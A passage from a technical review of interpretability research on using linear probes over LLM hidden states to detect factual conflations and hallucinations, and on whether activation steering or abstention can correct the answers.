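| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

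Every method works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Page views alone reach 0.87 on unassociated errors, which suggests that much of this success comes from distinguishing well-known people from obscure ones. That distinction would not help with the Clapton question, because both musicians are famous.

The hidden states show the same overlap. At layer 25 of 32, the last-token states for different right answers had an average cosine similarity with one another of about 0.2, as did the states for different associated errors. The average for unassociated errors was about 0.5, probably because those states contained less about the particular person and more of what the prompts had in common.

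Some of the similarity between right answers and associated errors comes from the labeling. Cheang and colleagues labeled errors as associated when they depended strongly on the name, so the model's attention to the name was bound to look similar in both groups. The probes on the name and the last token don't have quite the same problem, but associated errors were still much harder to detect with them.

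Associated errors make up a larger share of the errors about well-known people. They were about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular third of subjects, compared with about 1% on the least popular. But an associated error doesn't necessarily mean the model confused two things it can tell apart. It may never have learned the right answer, and Cheang and colleagues asked no check questions to find out.

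They also tried training the models to decline. After Llama was trained to refuse on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so for well-associated names the training did not distinguish errors from right answers. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for those errors to only 33%.

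### Does it matter whose hidden states the probe reads?

If a probe uses information that only one model has stored, it should work better on that model's own states than on another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly, using only the hidden state at the end of the question. For each model, the paper compared a probe on that model's own states with probes on the other models' states.

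On the full sets of factual questions, the best probe on another model usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as the best probe on the model itself. This is possible because different models tend to get the same questions wrong. A pair of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly also predicts quite well whether Llama will.

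Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the model's own states did have an advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets, but they had none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew with depth, starting roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the probed layers, as we would expect if it came from recalling facts.

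The advantage is small, though. The reported figure of about 5% is a share of the distance to a perfect score, not 5 points of AUROC. If another model's probe scores 0.50, closing 5% of the remaining distance gives 0.525. In a version of the test that added a larger model, the difference for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034.

The same results imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. These questions are hard cases, and the probes were trained on the full range of questions, where general difficulty is a better guide. Even so, there is little sign of a strong private signal that a monitor could use, and the probes seem to detect mostly how hard a question is.

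These probes also run before the model has written anything, so they can't compare a stored fact with an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a contradiction detector that makes this comparison.

### Which detectors survive cleaner tests?

Published detectors often score far above the 0.73 that the best ordinary probe reaches on Scientist QA. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) suggest that the benchmarks account for much of this gap. They tested 22 methods on six benchmarks, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the benchmarks put ready-made right and wrong answers in the prompt, and the right answers often differ in wording from the wrong ones.

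On the HaluEval benchmark, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without any access to the model. A probe called DRIFT, which reads how the hidden state changes between upper layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers instead, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

The other two collections contain answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, a mixture of question-answering tasks, DRIFT reached 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, while most methods that need no labelled examples stayed below 0.70. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes on upper layers are the main methods that still perform well. However, their wording comparison still scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so the text in this collection also contains clues.

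Tong and colleagues also tested SAPLMA. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.824 on HaluBench and 0.671 on the Scientist QA questions for which the model had stored the facts. The two tests differ in more than the kind of error, but a detector that does well on mixed errors won't necessarily do well on conflations.

The sixth collection, RAGTruth, tests whether a response is faithful to passages in the prompt. Both DRIFT and SAPLMA scored about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as unsolved and put every method between 0.43 and 0.57. But their results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, so their conclusion needs some caution.

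Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, get much better results on the same collection. A separate "observer" model reads the passages, the question and the finished response, and a linear probe on its middle layers estimates whether the passages fail to support part of the response. AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observers. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled responses for training, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 for training and testing combined. The larger dataset is a likely reason for the better results, though the two teams also built their probes differently.

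Probing the observer's hidden state worked better than prompting the observer for a verdict. The smallest observer, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.661 when prompted and 0.879 with the probe. So a probe can learn to compare a response with a text, at least when someone supplies the text and thousands of labeled examples, but that is a different task from comparing an answer with facts stored in the weights.

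### Detecting a problem without predicting the outcome

A monitor can also detect its target accurately without indicating whether the model's answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some, they replaced the model's earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying it by ten. A linear probe separated the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model.

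The same probe's score did not predict which altered problems the model would get wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The probe had learned to separate altered problems from clean ones, which does not require ranking the altered ones by outcome. A probe trained to predict the outcome might do better.

The detection result seems solid. It held on entirely new problems, and the probe also recognised kinds of alteration absent from its training data. The wrong values were in the prompt, though, so this doesn't test stored facts. It does show that a contradiction detector has to compare its reading with the final answer, because a model can hold conflicting information and still resolve the conflict correctly.

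### How many alarms would be right?

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if conflations are rare. Suppose that 2% of answers are conflations, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

- 200 are conflations, and the detector flags 160 of them.
- 9,800 are not, and the detector flags 980 of them.

Of the 1,140 alarms, 160 are right, which is 14%, or about one in seven. In general, if $p$ is the share of answers that are conflations, $s$ the share of conflations caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

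$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

If the probe still caught 80% of the conflations, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half of its alarms to be right.

At a middle threshold, one detector in the study by Cheang and colleagues caught 60.1% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32.1% of correct answers. If associated errors made up 2% of answers and all the others were correct, only about one alarm in 27 would be right. The detector caught 86.7% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. At the same 2% error rate, about one alarm in five would be right.

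One in seven might be acceptable if an alarm only starts a quick web search, but it would be far too low if each alarm withheld the answer from the user.

### What a contradiction detector would need

The simplest contradiction detector needs no access to the model's internal states. It takes the deciding statement from the question and prompts the model to judge, separately for each candidate, whether the statement is true. If the model answers "yes" for one candidate and "no" for the other, the detector flags the original answer if it named the candidate that got the "no".

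The counts from Hu and colleagues can be used to estimate how the detector would perform on Scientist QA, because every item already has the two check questions. The detector would flag every wrong choice the model made after answering both check questions correctly. It could flag a right choice only when the model had answered both check questions wrongly. When the model gives the same answer about both scientists, the detector flags nothing. The table applies these rules to the four low-thinking settings.

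| Model | Wrong choices flagged | Right choices flagged, at most | Alarms that are right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 424 of 699 (61%) | 25 of 2,226 | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 600 of 1,089 (55%) | 51 of 1,836 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 of 73 (78%) | 0 of 2,852 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 198 of 344 (58%) | 29 of 2,581 | 87% |

These figures are calculated from published counts, not measured by running a detector. The last column is high partly because errors are common in this benchmark. If only 2% of answers were wrong and Claude's other rates stayed the same, at least about half of the alarms would be right, which is still much better than one in seven because the false-alarm rate is at most about 1.1%.

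The estimate assumes that somebody has already identified the deciding fact and written questions about it, which gives the detector a large advantage. In ordinary use, a description with six clues and two candidates would need up to twelve check questions. If the user's question names no candidates, the system would also have to find a plausible rival. A "yes" or "no" can depend on how a question is worded, so a carefully designed system would ask each one in more than one way.

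A detector could also make better use of the answers by comparing the model's probabilities of "yes" for the two scientists, as Tong and colleagues' score for check questions does. The comparison can favour one scientist even when the model gives the same answer about both. The detector needs access to the probabilities, but it doesn't need to know which scientist is right.

An internal version would replace the check questions with a probe. It might save time, and it might reach facts that the model stores but fails to state when asked. It would need four parts:

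1. *A way to find the deciding claim.* For the Clapton answer, this is the claim that Clapton was not associated with the All-Stars.
2. *A probe for the stored fact.* The probe has to read whether the model links a given person to a given award, act or institution, including when no link exists.
3. *A comparison with the answer.* The detector should raise an alarm only if the stored fact and the claim conflict.
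4. *An option to give no verdict.* If the probe's reading is weak, the detector should stay silent, since the model may not have the fact.

The probe is the hardest part of the detector. In the work on geometric recall, linear probes on a person's name identified the right attribute for only 53–55% of the facts the models knew. A detector that flagged every answer such a probe disagreed with would flag nearly half of the right answers. A probe that tested whether a person is linked to a given attribute, yes or no, might be more accurate, because it wouldn't have to choose among many attributes. It would also suit negative constraints such as "never received the Nobel Prize" better than a probe that lists a person's best-known awards.

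Researchers could test this with Scientist QA. They would have to keep the people in the test questions out of the probe's training data, because the middle-layer probe did much better when it had been trained on them. To check that the probe's output depends on the particular fact, they could keep the same two scientists and change only the statement that determines the answer. A useful probe's output would switch when the answer does, but it would stay nearly the same if the probe were only responding to famous names or hard questions.

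The most important comparison is between the probe and the plain check questions. When the model answers both questions correctly, its answers already give the right verdict by definition, so a probe could only be faster. To improve accuracy, the probe would have to give the right verdict on the other items, where the model fails a check question in one wording but can state the fact in another.

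## Does changing a model's internal state correct the answer?

Correcting a wrong answer is a stronger test than detecting it, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. If researchers push the internal state towards the stored fact and the model then gives the right answer, that state can control the output. The push has to correct more answers than a random push of the same size, because some wrong answers are nearly tied with the right one and almost any disturbance will flip them. Researchers also have to count the right answers that the push makes wrong.

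### A push towards truth

The hopeful starting point is Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with LLaMA-7B and two chat models built from it, and used TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
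2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The best reached 83.3%.
3. For each of these heads, find the vector from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones.
4. While the model writes an answer, add a multiple of that vector to the head's output at every token.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The chat model Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Nearly all its answers were still informative, although a larger change to its internal state produced more "no comment" replies.

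Steering had a much smaller effect when Alpaca ranked ready-made answers instead of writing its own. It put the true answer first 31.9% of the time, up from 27.8%. With only 5% of the questions available as examples, steering raised LLaMA-7B's main score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%.

Li and colleagues also tried the same vectors on questions from other sources, where the model chose between the right answer and a plausible false one. This task is closer to the choice between Clapton and Stewart. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on search questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia.

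### Three attempts that mostly failed

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. They took the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, at the layer where a probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a wrong answer.

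A result of exactly zero is a little suspicious, because Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 questions wrong and in other studies even random pushes repair a few per cent of errors. The push may have been too weak to change many answers. Showing that the same code could change some other behaviour would have helped rule this out, but Roy and colleagues report no such control. They also didn't check whether the models had stored the answers. The two smallest models got only 10–13% of the questions right, so they probably often had no stored answer to push towards.

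*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered a large set of medical exam questions ten times each, reasoning at length. Liu selected the questions that the model got right at least six times and labelled its wrong attempts on them "overthinking". The model could clearly reach the correct answers to these questions, but its errors arose during long reasoning, not in recalling a single fact.

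A probe separated these errors from other wrong attempts with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing the more common of the two groups would have scored 66.7%, so the signal was weak. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on up to 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering aimed at each type of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and steering along the direction shared by all the error types lowered it by 12.1 points.

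These pushes were strong enough to change 38–56% of the answers in three versions that Liu examined more closely, and the same code successfully steered refusals. But the probe's confidence about a question did not predict how steering would affect the answer (correlation −0.002).

Liu also erased the overthinking direction from the residual stream. This corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction seems to overlap with something the model needs to answer correctly. This is tentative because a variant of the erasure that accounted for the spread within each group lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

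Adding a fixed vector to the internal state did not help, but another edit did. A small neural network, trained to compute a different change for each internal state, corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much wider gap between detecting hazards from the model's internal state and correcting its answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 65 of the hazards. Their most successful method on this model added the average difference between its internal states for caught and missed hazards. At its highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. Setting 20 hazard-related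 sparse autoencoder features to high values changed no verdicts.

The gap between the hazards a probe can detect and those the model flags is probably smaller than it looks. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that only distinguished doctor-written messages from real ones would therefore detect hazards with an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also scored the model's replies by searching for keywords, and a better search raised the measured share of hazards the model flagged from 45% to 73%.

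At the same rates of repair and damage, the method would not improve the accuracy of a model that was right 80% of the time, because in every hundred answers it would repair about five wrong ones and damage about five right ones.

### Why the best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering

In a simplified example, each internal state is a dot on a page. Dots for wrong answers centre on (0, 0) and dots for right answers centre on (4, 2). Both groups have a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically.

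The groups are easiest to tell apart by looking mostly at height. They differ less in height than in horizontal position, but heights vary so little within each group that the difference is clear. The best reading direction goes 1 unit across for every 8 up and gives an AUROC of about 0.94. The line joining the two centres goes 2 units across for every 1 up. Using it as a probe gives an AUROC of only 0.81, because the wide horizontal scatter makes the groups overlap.

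Steering aims to move a dot from where wrong answers usually lie to where right answers usually lie. A push along the reading direction moves it up the page but hardly across. This moves the dot only about 55% as far along the line between the centres as an equally long push along that line would. If later layers determine the answer mainly from the horizontal position, the push will have very little effect.

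Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, $\Sigma$ describes the scatter within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects for the scatter and gives a good reading direction. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards $\Delta\mu$.

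They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference between averages.

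Steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as steering with the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. Li and colleagues had already found that the difference between averages steered LLaMA-7B better than a probe's direction did. It raised the model's main score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's direction raised it to 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%.

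This can't be the main reason for the three failures above, though. All three studies had already tried differences between averages.

### Steering towards "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried to make models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. They asked three models 4,000 questions about facts of varying popularity, and took one main answer and five random samples for each. If all six were wrong, they called the error *uncertain* when at most two samples repeated the main answer, and *confident* when at least four did. They then steered the models towards "unknown", using the average difference in internal state between questions a model got wrong all six times and questions it got right at least once.

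| Change in abstentions, percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random push | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering towards "unknown" thus works on answers the model was already unsure of. It will probably work less well on conflations, because most of the errors Llama 3.1 8B made on Scientist QA despite knowing the facts were persistent, and persistent errors look like confident ones.

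In a third group of questions, the main answer was wrong but at least one sample was right. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while random pushes corrected 6–9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the push changed the answer in a few near-ties and did not retrieve facts. The groups were small, with 33 to 71 questions per model. The vector also came mostly from questions that the models declined to answer, so there was little reason to expect it to supply a particular name.

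### What was different when steering worked?

Ravulapalli and colleagues found that steering repaired many errors when a model mixed up pairings in its prompt. Their vectors were also differences between averages, so something else must explain the different result, and several other things differed between the studies.

| Study | Form of the answer | Target of the push | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
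| Roy and colleagues | Free text | Right answers in general | 0% |
| Liu | One of several options, after long reasoning | Right answers in general | About as many as it spoiled, or fewer |
| Basu and colleagues | Free text | Caught hazards in general | 24% at best |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | One word from a list of six | The word the probe chose | 10–67% |

**A specific target.** This seems to me the most important difference in principle, and a simple argument supports it.

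Adding a fixed vector changes the gap between the logits of "Stewart" and "Clapton" by roughly the same amount whatever the question asks. If it favours "Stewart", it helps when the answer is Stewart and hurts when the answer is Clapton. A fixed vector meant to make the model more truthful can therefore work only indirectly, for instance by making later layers give more weight to recalled facts. Adding a vector that favours the word a probe has picked for each question avoids this problem.

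*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a related result on school maths problems. Its noise control rotated a helpful patched state towards a random direction without changing the state's length. Whether Llama 3.1 8B still reached the right answer depended on the state's content, so the disturbance from patching did not by itself explain the correct answers. The control covered only patches that had already worked.

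**A known set of options.** In the repair experiments, both the probe and the scoring considered only the six listed words. This makes the task easier, but it also keeps a change in answer format from looking like a gain in accuracy. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose accuracy appeared to rise by 100 percentage points because, before steering, it had almost never given its answer in the required format. Known options aren't enough by themselves, since Liu's exam questions had them too.

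A single change to a model's internal state, made just before a one-word answer, can determine that answer. In a long answer, the model keeps computing after the change, and in Liu's experiments the error built up during the reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, could barely detect overthinking (54.4%, where guessing gives 50%).

The effect of steering depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a probe on Gemma 2 2B was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of steering at layer 13 had no effect.

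Billa attributes this to whether a layer's state already lines up with the output stage, measured by how often the logit lens ranks the right word first at that layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the measure's peak value predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 in five models, though all the tasks had single-token answers. The repairs in Pythia-1.4B worked at layer 12 of 24, so late layers aren't always necessary.

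Ravulapalli and colleagues asked only about pairings that were in the prompt, so the needed facts were certainly available to the model. A trivia question may ask about a fact that the model never stored, and changing the model's internal state can't retrieve such a fact.

The existing studies can't show which of these differences matters most, because none of them varied the differences one at a time. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not rerun the trivia or medical tasks with their own method. None of the steering studies here compared a general push with a specific one on the same stored facts. None of them steered a model towards the name a probe had chosen on questions like the Clapton one, after confirming with check questions that the model knew the distinguishing fact.

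### Detecting, then abstaining or asking again

A system can use a probe without steering the model. If the probe can identify the right answer, the system can output that answer. If the probe only estimates that an answer is likely to be wrong, the system can withhold it, ask again or look up the right one.

Liu tested withholding answers on the medical questions. When Llama gave only the 60% of answers that a correctness probe rated highest, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.3%. For every 1,000 questions, this withheld about 166 wrong answers and 234 right ones, which is half of the errors and about a third of the right answers. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, although this beat five measures of uncertainty taken from a single run.

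Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one worked better, but took more compute. It raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, without withholding any answers. Telling the model to criticise and revise its own answer, however, lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts helps when the model usually reaches the right answer. If the model confuses the two people in most attempts, the majority answer would be wrong, so the second attempt has to change something, for example by asking check questions, allowing more thinking or supplying the two people's profiles.

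Detecting likely errors can also limit the damage from steering. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering corrected some reasoning errors but made some right answers wrong, so its method steers only when a predictor flags a likely failure. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.83 on competition maths problems.

Sadeghi and Becker applied the same idea to their steering towards "unknown". In Llama, steering only on the questions a probe flagged cut the rise in abstentions on right answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. A simpler rule based on the entropy of the first answer token kept 90% of the benefit with about half the original rise in abstentions on right answers, but it did not meet their criteria in the other two models.

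Looking up the answers a probe flags can fix errors that steering cannot. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a fact, such as who coaches a team, had changed since a model's training ended. The probes' AUROC was 0.80–0.93 across six models. In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for entropy.

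The models can't have stored changes that happened after their training, so these probes predict errors. They presumably detect how likely a fact is to go out of date, which is enough for deciding which answers to look up.
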